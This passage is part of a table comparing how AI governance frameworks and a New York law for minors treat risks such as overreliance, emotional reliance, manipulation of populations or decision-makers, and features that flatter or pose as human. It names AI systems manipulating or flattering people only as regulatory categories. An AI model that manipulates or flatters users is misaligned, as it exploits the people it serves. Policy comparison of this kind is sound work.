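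| Microsoft | Overreliance, by scoring a product's design | Overreliance, through an automatic fail in design scoring | Emotional reliance |
| EU code of practice | Manipulation | Manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |
| NIST profile | No required tests | None; voluntary | Anthropomorphism, overreliance, emotional reliance |
| International AI Safety Report | No required tests | None; advisory | Overreliance, manipulation, emotional reliance |
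| New York law for minors, from January 2027 | No model tests; age checks | Features that pose as human, flatter or simulate an emotional relationship | None |
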